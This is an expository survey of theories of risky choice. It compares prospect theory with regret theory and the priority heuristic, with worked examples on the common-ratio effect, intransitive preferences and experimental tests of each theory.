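# Regret theory, the priority heuristic and decision by sampling as rivals to prospect theory

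## Prospect theory and the question of how people choose

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain results. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992, and it is probably the most prominent account of risky choice. Two curves are central to the theory. One converts gains and losses of money into subjective value, and the other converts stated probabilities into the weights that people's choices reveal. Researchers estimate the shape of both curves by fitting them to choices. Regret theory (1982), the priority heuristic (2006) and decision by sampling (2006) are rival theories that start from what people compare when they choose.

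### Gambles and expected utility

Most of the research uses gambles, which are options that pay stated amounts with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of £2,000 and otherwise nothing. Few decisions outside a laboratory come with stated probabilities, but gambles let an experimenter control everything the chooser knows. Stewart (2009), in *Decision by Sampling*, repeats a common comparison in the field, that gambles are to the study of risky choice what the fruit fly is to genetics.

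The oldest rule for choosing between gambles is to take the one with the higher expected value, which is the sum of a gamble's amounts, each multiplied by its probability. The rule fails quickly. A sure £1,000 and a 50% chance of £2,000 have the same expected value, yet most people take the sure £1,000. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a repair. He kept the multiplying and adding but replaced each amount x with its utility u(x), a measure of what the money is worth to the person:

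expected utility = the sum of p × u(x) over all the outcomes

If utility rises more and more slowly as the amount grows, £1,000 has more than half the utility of £2,000, so a person who maximises expected utility will choose a sure £1,000 over an even chance of £2,000 or nothing. Economists still use expected utility theory as their model of a rational individual.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper contains a pair of choices that no version of expected utility theory can accommodate. In the first choice, people could have 3,000 for sure or 4,000 with probability .80, and 80% took the sure amount. In the second they could have 3,000 with probability .25 or 4,000 with probability .20, and now 65% took the 4,000 gamble. The second choice is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the two majorities imply:

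- First choice: u(3,000) > .80 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) is more than .80.
- Second choice: .25 × u(3,000) < .20 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) is less than .80.

No utility curve satisfies both lines. Expected value cannot explain the choices either, since it is higher for the 4,000 gamble both times (3,200 against 3,000, then 800 against 750). The preference reverses when the winning probabilities of both gambles are cut by the same factor, a pattern called the common-ratio effect. Stewart notes that many individuals show both preferences when they face both choices, so the effect is not just a product of combining different people's answers.

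Economists have recently disputed how much of the effect is real. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and this noise can imitate the effect. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so noise of the same size has more influence on the second choice. For example, someone who follows expected utility theory but makes random errors might pick the sure 3,000 in the first choice 80% of the time. If the errors follow a logistic curve, a standard assumption, that person will pick the 3,000 gamble in the second choice only about 59% of the time.

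In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking participants for amounts instead of choices. For the 1979 pair, they would ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what sum, offered with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory requires the same answer to both questions. Among 900 online participants, they found no systematic common-ratio preference.

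Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) replied in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They showed that noise can bias the valuation method too, and proposed a stricter test on choices, which requires the majority preference to flip between the two choices. Noise of the kind just described can move a majority of 80% towards 50% but not past it, so it can't produce a flip. An earlier survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues (2023), *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, covered 143 experimental designs and found the effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. On the stricter test, the effect appears in 41% of the 143 and its reverse in 7%. In the data McGranaghan and colleagues collected, each appears in 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower rate to the gambles used, because earlier experimenters had kept to a narrow range of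 amounts and probabilities and the effect weakens outside it.

The 1979 pair easily passes the stricter test, because support for the 3,000 option falls from 80% to 35%. This pattern is therefore something for a theory of choice to explain, although it holds only for some gambles.

### The two curves

Kahneman and Tversky kept Bernoulli's method of multiplying and adding but changed its inputs. Their value function applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, whereas Bernoulli's utility applied to total wealth. Another of their 1979 problems, in which two groups chose between the same final sums, shows why they made the change. One group received 1,000 and then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more; 84% took the sure 500. The other group received 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000;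 69% gambled.

The formulas in general use come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The value function is:

v(x) = x^.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^.88 for a loss of x

The exponent of .88 bends the curve slightly, so each further unit of money counts a little less than the one before. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. Its value of 2.25 means that a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain, whereas a value of 1 would give them the same weight.

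The probability weighting function is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is .61 for gains and .69 for losses. A γ of 1 would leave probabilities unchanged. Lower values raise small probabilities and reduce moderate and large ones, making the curve steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. The underlying data show the same pattern. The median participant valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, well above its expected value, and a 95% chance at only $78. Attitudes to risk were reversed for losses, where a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8 and a 95% chance was as bad as a sure loss of $84. The overweighting of small probabilities is one explanation for why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

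When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version weights the best one first and then works down. If a gamble pays $150 with probability .25 and $50 otherwise, the $150 receives a weight of w(.25), about .29, and the $50 receives the remaining .71. The original theory weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose a gamble that was worse in every respect. Each gamble in the 1979 pair has only one gain, so its value is w(p) × v(x).

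Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from a small sample of 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and lists of sure amounts. They fitted the curves to each student's choices separately and reported the medians.

Applied to the 1979 pair, the formulas give w(.80) ≈ .61, w(.20) ≈ .26 and w(.25) ≈ .29, while v(4,000) is about 1.29 times v(3,000). If v(3,000) counts as one unit, then:

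- First choice: the sure 3,000 is worth 1, and the 4,000 gamble is worth .61 × 1.29, or about .78. The sure amount wins.
- Second choice: the 3,000 gamble is worth .29, and the 4,000 gamble is worth .26 × 1.29, or about .34. The 4,000 gamble wins.

Prospect theory predicts both majority choices, almost entirely because of probability weighting. With the same value function and unweighted probabilities, the 4,000 gamble would also have the higher value in the first choice, by 1.03 to 1. Weighting lowers .80 to .61 but leaves certainty at 1, so the sure amount is preferred. In the second choice, weighting brings .20 and .25 closer together in relative terms, so the gamble with the larger prize is preferred.

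### Fitting and prediction

This result is more impressive if the model's free parameters were fixed beforehand, which is prediction, than if they were set on the same data used to judge the model, which is fitting. Fitting makes a flexible model look better than it is, because the parameters also adjust to chance features of that data set. The 1992 estimates came from other people and other gambles, so to that extent the calculation above is a prediction. But Kahneman and Tversky had given the weighting curve its general shape to accommodate choices like these.

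Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, found that prospect theory matched 91% of majority choices on 56 problems from the 1992 study when its parameters were fitted to those problems, and an average of 79% when they were taken from other studies. On 100 randomly generated pairs of gambles, the figures were 99% and 82%.

The borrowed numbers also differ a good deal. Brandstätter and colleagues list estimates from two further data sets, published by Lopes and Oden in 1999 and by Erev and colleagues in 2002. Here is what all three sets imply for the 1979 pair, again with v(3,000) as the unit.

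| Source of the estimates | Exponent of the value function | γ for gains | First choice: 4,000 gamble against sure 3,000 | Second choice: 4,000 gamble against 3,000 gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | .88 | .61 | .78 against 1 | .34 against .29 |
| Lopes and Oden | .55 | .70 | .79 against 1 | .300 against .293 |
| Erev and colleagues | .33 | .75 | .78 against 1 | .27 against .29 |

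All three sets of estimates predict the first choice correctly. On the second, the Lopes and Oden estimates only just favour the 4,000 gamble, and the estimates from Erev and colleagues favour the wrong one. Prospect theory can always produce the common-ratio effect with suitable curves, but whether it predicts the effect in a given case depends on which curves a researcher uses.

### As-if models and process models

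A model could predict every choice and still be wrong about how people choose. An as-if model predicts choices without claiming to describe the mental steps behind them. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory as a model of this kind, arguing that people behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities, whether or not they do. A process model describes the steps, so researchers can test it on the steps as well as on the choices.

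It isn't obvious whether prospect theory describes how people choose or only predicts what they choose. Read as a process, it would have people convert every amount into a value and every probability into a weight, multiply each value by its weight, add up the products and compare the totals. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, find that hardly credible and count prospect theory among models that are "almost surely wrong as descriptions of true psychological processes". Tversky and Kahneman claimed less than their critics sometimes suppose. They described a first phase in which people frame the options and a second in which people value them, but they had no formal theory of the first. They also accepted that people facing a complex problem use shortcuts, such as cancelling what the options have in common, and that these shortcuts resist formal analysis because they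 change with the wording and the context.

Brandstätter and colleagues object that nobody has observed a person turning a probability of .20 into a weight of .26. Researchers infer the .26 by assuming that people multiply weights by values, and then finding the weight that fits their choices. Experimenters observe only the choices, and a theory without any multiplication might predict the same ones. Stewart similarly holds that people do not carry tables in their heads for converting money into utility, and that prospect theory's fitted curves summarise choices without explaining how anyone makes them.

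An as-if theorist can fairly reply that this is no defect in a theory meant to predict choices. That reply is weaker when two theories predict the same choices for different reasons, because telling them apart then takes other evidence. One source is response times. If people stop as soon as they have found a good enough reason, they should decide faster when the first thing they check settles the matter. A theory on which people always use all the information gives no reason to expect that difference. Another source is records of what people look at, which experimenters collect by tracking eye movements or by hiding the amounts and probabilities behind boxes on a screen that participants open with a mouse. Someone who multiplies amounts by probabilities might be expected to look back and forth between an amount and its own probability, while someone who compares amounts directly should look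 from one gamble to the other. Neither kind of record is conclusive, since people can look at a number and then ignore it.

### The assumptions in dispute

Prospect theory gives each gamble a value that does not depend on the alternative. This commits it to transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, because A must then have a higher value than C. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, rejects the assumption that people value each option on its own.

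Prospect theory also assumes that people weigh possible outcomes and add them up, so a large enough prize can make up for a poor chance of winning it. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reject that assumption in their priority heuristic.

Finally, the value function in prospect theory is fixed, so a gain of 3,000 has the same subjective value for a person whatever other sums they have recently come across. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown rejected the idea that amounts have stable subjective values when they proposed decision by sampling in 2006.

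## Regret theory: judging an option against the one given up

Regret theory assumes that the worth of an outcome depends partly on what a person gave up to get it. In Loomes and Sugden's view, someone who turns down a sure 3,000 for an 80% chance of 4,000 and then wins nothing is worse off than someone who never had the choice, because the first person knows they could have had 3,000. Loomes and Sugden assumed that people foresee both this regret and the pleasure of having picked the better option, and take them into account when they choose.

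Two related theories appeared in the same year. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, argued that money alone does not fully describe an outcome, and that some apparent failures of expected utility theory arise because people accept a smaller financial return to avoid regret. Peter Fishburn's theory has similar mathematics but applies to probability distributions. It is therefore unaffected by which outcomes of the two gambles occur together, which matters a great deal in Loomes and Sugden's theory.

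### The model

Loomes and Sugden describe a decision as a list of possible states of the world, such as the number drawn in a lottery, each with its own probability. In any one state, each gamble pays a definite amount. A person who gets x, and would have got y from the other gamble, receives:

c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

Here c(x) is the satisfaction that x would bring if it had simply arrived, without any choice. R adds something when x is better than y and subtracts something when it is worse. The person multiplies the result for each state by the state's probability, adds up the products for each gamble and chooses the gamble with the higher total. Subtracting one total from the other gives a shorter rule. The person chooses A over B when

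the sum of p × Q(c(x) − c(y)) over all the states is positive,

where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d). Without regret or its opposite, Q(d) is just d, and the rule reduces to expected utility theory. The distinctive assumption is that Q is convex for positive d, which means that it rises more and more steeply. One difference of 20 then counts for more than two differences of 10.

That assumption can explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose that c(x) is x, and that Q(d) is d² for gains and −d² for losses. Someone with a 1% risk of losing 100 can insure against it for 1. Going without insurance leaves them 99 worse off in the bad state and 1 better off otherwise, which scores −.01 × 99² + .99 × 1², or about −97, so they insure. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 100 scores about +97, so they buy it. Regret theory produces this combination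 without changing the probabilities, whereas prospect theory explains it by the overweighting of small probabilities.

### The 1979 pair

The same Q applies to the choice between 3,000 and 4,000, with amounts in thousands. The scores below are for the 4,000 gamble, so a negative total means the person takes the 3,000 option. States in which neither option pays add nothing to the total.

| | Both pay | Only the 4,000 gamble pays | Only the 3,000 option pays | Total |
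|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, d | 1 | 4 | −3 | |
| Q(d) | 1 | 16 | −9 | |
| First choice: probabilities | .80 | 0 | .20 | −1.0 |
| Second choice, independent draws: probabilities | .05 | .15 | .20 | +.65 |
| Second choice, 4,000 gamble pays only when the other does: probabilities | .20 | 0 | .05 | −.25 |

Regret theory predicts the common-ratio effect when the two gambles are drawn independently. The 4,000 gamble is preferred in the second choice because there is a 15% chance that it pays and the other does not, and Q magnifies the large difference between those outcomes. If the 4,000 gamble pays only when the other one does, that chance disappears. Each combination of outcomes in which at least one gamble pays is then a quarter as likely as in the first choice, so the preference cannot reverse, whatever the shapes of c and Q.

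Regret theory predicts that choices will change if an experimenter rearranges which outcomes occur together, even if each gamble's amounts and probabilities stay the same. Prospect theory predicts no change. Kahneman and Tversky's problems did not specify which outcomes occurred together, so regret theory fits their results only if participants thought of the gambles as independent.

### Preferences that run in a circle

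Pairing can also make preferences violate transitivity. Here are three gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

A pays 10 less than B in two states and 20 more in the third. With the squared Q, the score is (−100 − 100 + 400)/3, or about +67, so the person prefers A. B has the same advantage over C, and C over A. But all three gambles offer equal chances of 10, 20 and 30, so they are equally good under any theory that values each gamble on its own.

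Loomes and Sugden thought cyclical preferences could be rational. Regret is a real experience, and a person who can foresee it has reason to take it into account. Having A after giving up B is also a different experience from having A after giving up C, so on their view a cycle need not involve a contradiction.

Critics reply that a trader could exploit someone with these preferences. A person who holds A would swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, paying a little each time and ending up with the original gamble and less money. A defender can answer that someone who knows all three gambles are available is no longer choosing between two, so the two-gamble formula doesn't apply. A simpler problem remains. A person who strictly prefers A to B will still prefer A if every amount in B rises by a small enough sum, and would then turn down a gamble with plainly better chances.

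### Pairing and event-splitting

Loewenfeld (2024) explains in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* that, within the general family of models that includes regret theory, preferences depend on pairing if and only if they violate transitivity. Experiments on pairing and experiments on cycles therefore test the same assumption.

In the late 1980s, Loomes and Sugden reported that changes in pairing shifted choices as regret theory predicts. Chris Starmer and Sugden then found a flaw in these experiments, which they described in 1993. One of their tasks shows the problem. One gamble pays 11 with probability .45, and the other pays 7 with probability .55. If they never pay together, an experimenter can display the choice in two columns:

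| | 45% | 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble paying 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Gamble paying 7 | 0 | 7 |

If they pay together as often as possible, the display needs three:

| | 45% | 10% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble paying 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble paying 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Regret theory predicts that the gamble paying 11 will be less attractive in the three-column version, because it no longer has a large advantage over a payment of zero. With the squared Q, its score falls from 27.5 to 2.3. But the three-column version also splits the 7 into two entries with smaller probabilities. This is called event-splitting, and it would also push people towards the gamble paying 7, because they tend to give an outcome more weight when it is listed more than once. When Starmer and Sugden kept the number of entries constant, the effect of pairing shrank and was no longer statistically significant, although it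 still tended in the predicted direction.

The same flaw reappeared two decades later in research on salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published in 2012. In this theory people also compare what two gambles pay in the same state, but because of attention instead of regret. They give extra weight to states where the two amounts contrast strikingly. Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, showed that the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory, which is in turn a special case of a more general regret theory that Loomes and Sugden published in 1987.

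Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting*, separated the two effects in an experiment with 296 students in Beijing, using the Allais paradox. In one version, the riskier gamble paid 125 with probability .33 and nothing with probability .01, while the safer one paid 120 in both cases. With the remaining probability of .66, both gambles paid the same amount, either 120 or nothing. Under expected utility theory, this shared amount should not affect the choice, but people often choose the safer gamble when it is 120 and the riskier one when it is nothing. Salience theory predicts this pattern when the gambles are independent, but not when both pay the shared amount in the same state.

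For half of the students, changing the pairing also changed the number of columns, as in the earlier studies. The others always saw five columns. Across three sets of amounts, event-splitting raised the frequency of the Allais pattern by 34 percentage points. Pairing alone lowered it by about 1 point on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. The separate estimates for pairing were +11, −1 and −14 points, with no consistent direction.

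### Cycles and random error

In 1989 and 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for cycles by asking people to choose between each pair from a set of three gambles. One set, which Loewenfeld reproduces, consisted of a 60% chance of 8, a 30% chance of 18 and a sure 4. Regret theory allows a person to prefer the 8 gamble to the 18 gamble, the 18 gamble to the sure 4, and the sure 4 to the 8 gamble. Someone with c(x) = x^.8 and the squared Q would have these preferences. A convex Q rules out the opposite cycle. The experimenters reasoned that if cycles were only random mistakes, neither direction should be more common. They found more cycles in the predicted direction.

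Mistakes can produce this imbalance, however, if some choices are harder than others. Suppose someone has a transitive real ranking, with the 8 gamble first, then the 18 gamble, then the sure 4. They choose wrongly 10% of the time when the 18 gamble is involved, but 40% of the time between the 8 gamble and the sure 4, which they find almost equally good. They will show the predicted cycle in .9 × .9 × .4 of cases, or 32%, and the opposite cycle in fewer than 1%. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti argued in 1993 that decision errors probably explained the observed cycles.

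Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made the related point in 2011 that preferences may vary from one moment to the next while always remaining transitive. Suppose a person ranks three gambles A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest of the time. That person will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often. The majority choices form a cycle, although the person never holds a cyclic preference. An experimenter therefore needs more evidence than a cycle in the averages to reject transitivity.

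### Measuring the regret function

An experiment might fail to find cycles because it uses the wrong amounts. Whether a person cycles over a given set of gambles depends on the shapes of their c and Q, and for a long time nobody had measured Q. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2007; journal version 2010) introduced a two-stage method for measuring it.

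They began with a choice between two gambles. One paid €200 with probability ⅓ and €100 otherwise; the other paid a larger prize with probability ⅓ and €40 otherwise. They adjusted the larger prize until the student was indifferent, then replaced the €200 with that prize and repeated the procedure. Each new prize has to make up for the same €60 difference in the other state, so the prizes are equally spaced in c, whatever the shape of Q. For the median student, the prizes were €390, €610, €810, €1,000 and €1,220.

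In the second stage they varied the probabilities. For example, one gamble paid €610 with probability p and €200 otherwise, while the other paid €200 with probability p and €390 otherwise. The first gamble is ahead by two steps with probability p, and the second by one step with probability 1 − p. At the point of indifference, therefore, p × Q(two steps) = (1 − p) × Q(one step). The median p was .40, which makes Q(two steps) about one and a half times Q(one step). Continuing in this way gave the following median values:

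| Steps of difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 3.18 | 4.33 |

From the second step onwards, each step adds more than the last, as regret theory requires. Of the 56 students in the analysis, 30 had a mostly convex Q and 12 a mostly concave one. Another 26 students were left out, most of them because they were too averse to risk for the procedure to work. Bleichrodt and colleagues also used the individual estimates to predict answers to a version of the Allais paradox from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. The predicted majorities for the typical choices were 54% and 64%, well below the 82% and 83% in the original study.

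At the bottom of the scale, most students' answers did not fit a convex Q. Convexity requires two steps to count for more than twice as much as one, but for 41 of the 56 students they counted for less. The median values imply that a person would choose B over A in the three-state example if the amounts were one step apart, contrary to regret theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that small sums may not provoke regret, or that students started from a probability of 50% and adjusted it too little. A consistency check raised further doubts. When the researchers measured the value of two steps with a different pair of gambles, the median answer implied about 2.8 instead of 1.5. One gamble in that pair guaranteed the median student at least €610, so the student may have seen anything less as a loss.

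Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo used this method in 2015 for the most demanding test of cycles. They measured each participant's functions and then built sets of three gambles designed to make that person cycle. In their simulations, the chance of detecting the cycles was almost 100% if regret theory and the measurements were right, but the predicted cycles did not appear. The measurements could be at fault instead of the theory, since participants in a chained procedure can gain by overstating their early answers, and Andersson and colleagues (2023) failed to find the same convex Q among online workers. But rejecting the measurements also means giving up the best direct evidence that Q is convex.

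### Gambles that differ only in their pairing

Most tests of pairing can miss a weak sensitivity to regret, because someone who strongly prefers a 45% chance of 11 to a 55% chance of 7 will choose it however the outcomes are paired. Loewenfeld and Zheng's *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (May 2026) avoids this by using gambles with identical distributions, like A and B in the three-state example, so that only the pairing can produce a systematic preference. The number of entries also stays the same, which rules out event-splitting as an explanation.

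Anyone with a convex Q should choose A, which pays much more than the other gamble in one state and slightly less in two. Across one laboratory and two online experiments with 919 participants, a small but consistent majority of choices were for the other gamble, which pays more in two of the three states. Most people showed no consistent preference, but about 17% reliably chose that gamble, even after the experimenters had added a bonus to every amount in A. A statistical search for groups with similar patterns of choice found no group that behaved as regret theory predicts.

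This is stronger evidence against the theory than the earlier null results, because even a slight regret effect should have been visible. Loewenfeld and Zheng tested a possible defence of the theory, that people anticipate regret only when they expect to find out what they missed. Revealing the outcomes immediately after some choices made no difference.

### Is it a process model?

Unlike prospect theory, regret theory specifies what people compare, but its formula requires them to calculate a difference for every state, transform it, multiply it by a probability and add up the results. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig class it with the modified versions of expected utility theory, which is fair in this respect. Regret theory does not specify the order in which people examine the states or when they stop, so it has no clear implications for response times.

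Theories like regret theory can be tested with more than people's choices. Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018), in *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, recorded what participants looked at before choosing, to test whether features of prospect theory such as loss aversion correspond to patterns of attention. Regret theory would similarly predict that people look back and forth between the amounts that different options would yield in the same event.

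Loewenfeld and Zheng came close to testing this by changing the layout of their gambles. In the standard display, amounts that occurred together stood in the same column, so participants might have compared them only because they were next to each other. In a second display, the columns looked the same as in the standard one, but the two gambles paid identical amounts in every state. Only 9% of participants consistently favoured the gamble that showed the higher amount in more columns. In a third display, each column showed the same amount for both gambles, and participants had to search across columns to find which amounts would occur together. In this display, 22% consistently favoured the gamble that paid more in more states. Some people, then, do make the comparison at the centre of regret theory, even when it takes effort, but they do not give large differences the extra weight that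 the theory assigns to them.

It is still unclear what they do instead. In October 2024, Loewenfeld and Zheng (*Correlation sensitivity*) registered an experiment to distinguish two explanations. One keeps the formula but makes Q concave, so that large differences count for proportionately less. The other is that people choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more than its rival, regardless of how much more.

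## The priority heuristic: deciding on one reason at a time

Brandstätter and colleagues proposed the priority heuristic, in which a person choosing between two gambles compares them one feature at a time, stops at the first difference that is large enough, and chooses based on that difference alone. Unlike regret theory and prospect theory, it involves no multiplying or adding. In this literature, a heuristic is a rule that saves effort by ignoring some information.

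### The algorithm

For gambles with one or two possible outcomes, all of them gains or zero, the steps are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain in either gamble, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower probability.
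3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Brandstätter and colleagues call the features that people compare "reasons". They assume that people round the tenth in step 1 to the nearest prominent number, meaning a power of ten, or half or twice a power of ten (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on).

In the first choice of the 1979 pair, the largest gain is 4,000. A tenth of that is 400, which the heuristic rounds to 500. The minimum gains are 3,000 for the sure amount and zero for the gamble. They differ by more than 500, so the comparison ends at step 1 and the person takes the sure 3,000. In the second choice, both minimum gains are zero. The chances of getting nothing are .80 and .75, only 5 points apart, so the person chooses by the larger prize and takes the 4,000 gamble. Both predictions match the majority's choices. Unlike regret theory, the heuristic makes the same prediction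 whether or not the two gambles pay together.

For losses, people compare the minimum loss, then its probability, then the maximum loss. They prefer lower losses and a higher probability of the minimum loss. This reverses attitudes to risk without a curved value function. Between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, the minimum losses are 500 and zero, so the person gambles, as 69% did in Kahneman and Tversky's problem. If a gamble has more than two outcomes, the maximum gains must also differ by at least a tenth to decide the choice. If they don't, people compare the probabilities of the maximum gains as a fourth reason. The heuristic ignores everything between the minimum and the maximum.

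Brandstätter and colleagues took the order of reasons from earlier research and a small experiment. They put the minimum gain first because people are usually cautious about gains. To find the second reason, they gave 41 students four choices between gambles with a minimum gain of zero, such as a 50% chance of €500 against a 10% chance of €2,500. On average, 81% of the students chose the gamble with the better chance of winning, so the researchers put probability second. They based the one-tenth threshold on the decimal number system and describe it as a first, crude estimate. They keep it fixed for everyone, so the heuristic has no free parameters.

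### Tversky's gambles

Because small differences don't count, they can add up to a cycle. In 1969 Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of these five gambles, each of which pays the prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Prize | Probability of winning | Chose it over the next gamble in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | .29 | 65% |
| B | $4.75 | .33 | 73% |
| C | $4.50 | .38 | 73% |
| D | $4.25 | .42 | 75% |
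| E | $4.00 | .46 | |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 4 or 5 points in probability, so the heuristic goes to step 3 and selects the larger prize: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. A and E differ by 17 points, so the heuristic stops at step 2 and selects E, completing a cycle that prospect theory can't produce. People chose E over A 63% of the time. The heuristic predicts nine of the ten majority choices among the five gambles, and the exception is a near tie, with 51% choosing A over D.

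It is as unclear here as it was for regret theory whether such cycles are more than random error. Birnbaum (2010) looked for cycles that a model of the same family predicts, but the data did not confirm them.

### The contest of 2006

Brandstätter and colleagues then tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four published sets, comparing it with the 1992 version of prospect theory and two other theories that weight outcomes and add them up. Lola Lopes's security-potential/aspiration theory combines weighted amounts with the probability of reaching a target sum. In Michael Birnbaum and Alfredo Chavez's transfer-of-attention-exchange model, an outcome's weight depends partly on how the gamble is listed, so it allows for event-splitting.

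The test was to predict what the majority chose, and the rivals used parameters fitted to other problem sets. Where prospect theory had several sets of estimates, the table gives the average.

| Source of the problems | Number | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory | Security-potential/aspiration | Transfer of attention exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | 14 | 100% | 64% | 36% | 71% |
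| Lopes and Oden, 1999 (five outcomes) | 90 | 87% | 73% | – | 63% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 56 | 89% | 79% | 73% | – |
| Erev and colleagues, 2002 (random gambles) | 100 | 85% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| Overall | 260 | 87% | 77% | 79% | 69% |

A dash marks a set to which that theory's parameters had been fitted, so the overall scores cover somewhat different problems. Prospect theory's best results don't show in the averages. It tied with the heuristic on the five-outcome gambles, at 87%, and beat it on the random ones, scoring 89%.

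This is an impressive result for a rule with no adjustable parameters, but it is weaker evidence about how people choose. With the parameter estimates from Erev and colleagues, prospect theory made the same prediction as the heuristic on 89% of the problems, and those problems can't show which theory is better. Birnbaum and LaCroix (2008) pointed out that none of the original studies had been designed to test the heuristic. Brandstätter and colleagues saw that as a handicap for the heuristic, since three of the four sets of problems had been designed to show the strengths of its rivals.

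They also found that the heuristic predicts choices poorly when expected values differ greatly. One random problem offered a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19. The chances of getting nothing differ by 12 points, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the second gamble, but most chose the first, which has four times the expected value. In a further 450 problems, the heuristic beat every rival by at least 16 percentage points when expected values were about equal, but it did little better than chance when one was nearly six times the other. On those unequal problems, choosing the higher expected value worked about as well as any theory. Brandstätter and colleagues concluded that the heuristic applies to difficult choices, in which the larger expected value is no more than about twice the smaller.

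### Choices designed to test it

Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, kept within that limit. In one choice, 167 undergraduates could have a gamble that paid $50 or $20, or a riskier one that paid $100 or $5. The minimum gains differ by $15 and a tenth of the maximum is $10, so a person using the heuristic takes the safer gamble without looking at the probabilities. Birnbaum varied the probability of the better prize, always keeping it the same for both gambles:

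| Probability of the better prize | .9 | .7 | .5 | .3 | .1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share preferring the safer gamble | 24% | 41% | 66% | 83% | 87% |

The estimates allow for random error, which Birnbaum measured by asking every question twice. The heuristic predicts that the estimates will be the same across the row. Any theory that multiplies amounts by probabilities can explain the trend, because the extra $50 matters more when people are likely to win it.

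Birnbaum's main test used three-outcome gambles with different probabilities and nearly equal expected values, and the heuristic predicted only one of eight majority choices. In their 2008 reply in *Psychological Review*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig had allowed that people may use other rules when two gambles share the same probabilities, but that exception does not cover these gambles. Prospect theory also failed this test. In one pair of choices, an estimated 62% of participants had preferences that the 1992 version rules out, whatever the shapes of its curves. The transfer-of-attention-exchange model predicted the main pattern with parameters from earlier research.

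Those fixed parameters matter because the heuristic's defenders had accused Birnbaum of neglecting the difference between fitting and prediction. In *Postscript*, their final contribution to the 2008 exchange, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig complained that models with free parameters can take on an enormous number of forms. That is a fair objection to a model fitted after the results are known, but it has little force against predictions fixed in advance.

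Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the heuristic's reasons independently of one another. Fifty students each chose between 32 pairs of imaginary horse bets. The minimum gains differed by either a seventh or a fourteenth of the maximum, so they should have settled the choice in half of the pairs. The probabilities of the minimum gains differed by about 5 or 40 points. Here is one of the pairs:

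- Riskier bet: 126 with probability .54, otherwise 82.
- Safer bet: 103 with probability .14, otherwise 100.

The minimum gains differ by 18, more than the required 10, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the safer bet. But 76% chose the riskier one, which yields only a little less in the bad case and has a much better chance of the higher prize. In choices that the minimum gains should have decided, participants chose the riskier bet 61% of the time when the probabilities differed by 5 points and 88% of the time when they differed by 40.

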